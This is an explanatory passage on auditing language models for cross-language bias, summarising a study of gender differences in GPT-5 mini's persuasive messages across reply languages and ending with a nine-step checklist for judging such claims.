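An auditor can avoid translating prompts by keeping them in English and asking the model to reply in another language. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5 mini and 16 reply languages, including English, in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*. They asked the model to write messages, such as one persuading "my female coworker" or "my male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. The prompts stayed the same apart from the recipient's gender and the reply language, so the recipient's gender was equally clear each time.

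GPT-4o compared each pair of messages on 19 features, such as warmth and directness, then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. Messages to women were generally more affectionate and polite than messages to men, and less direct. These differences went in the same direction across languages, but the gap was significantly larger in Chinese than in every other language except English.

The replies were in different languages, which could have affected how GPT-4o scored them. To check this, Pauli and colleagues translated the replies into English and had GPT-4o score them again. The total gender gap usually changed by 2% to 14%, but by more in some languages, including Vietnamese. Translation can itself make a text more neutral in tone, so a change in score could come from either the judge or the translation.

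This design shows only how GPT-5 mini writes in Chinese when prompted in English, which is narrower than what most users would ask about. Its responses to Chinese prompts may differ. To separate the effects of prompt language and reply language, an auditor could test all four combinations of English and Chinese prompts and replies. The Chinese prompts would still need careful translation, but the comparison would show whether the difference arises when the model reads the question or when it writes the answer.

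### A checklist for cross-language claims

A reader can use these steps, in order, to judge a claim that a model treats people better or more equally in one language.

1. **Identify the claim.** Decide whether it is about the average output in each language, the gap between groups, or a change in that gap, and who benefits from a higher score.
2. **Compare the prompts.** Find out whether native speakers checked the translations. If people wrote the prompts locally, look for differences in topic and source.
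3. **Look for a rewording test.** The difference between languages should be larger than the difference between two wordings or translations in the same language.
4. **Check the signal.** Names should suggest the same group in each country, and grammar should not reveal gender in only one language.
5. **Check the judge.** Look for a test on identical content in every language, and for ratings by people who speak those languages.
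6. **Count the missing answers.** The researchers should report refusals and unreadable answers for each language and group, and show whether the result survives the best and worst cases.
7. **Look beyond the average.** Check whether a few items cause the difference, or whether opposite preferences cancel out.
8. **Check the statistics.** The test should cover the difference between the languages, not just the gap in each one, with a correction if the researchers made many comparisons.
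9. **Limit the conclusion.** Apply it only to the model version, languages and task that the researchers tested.
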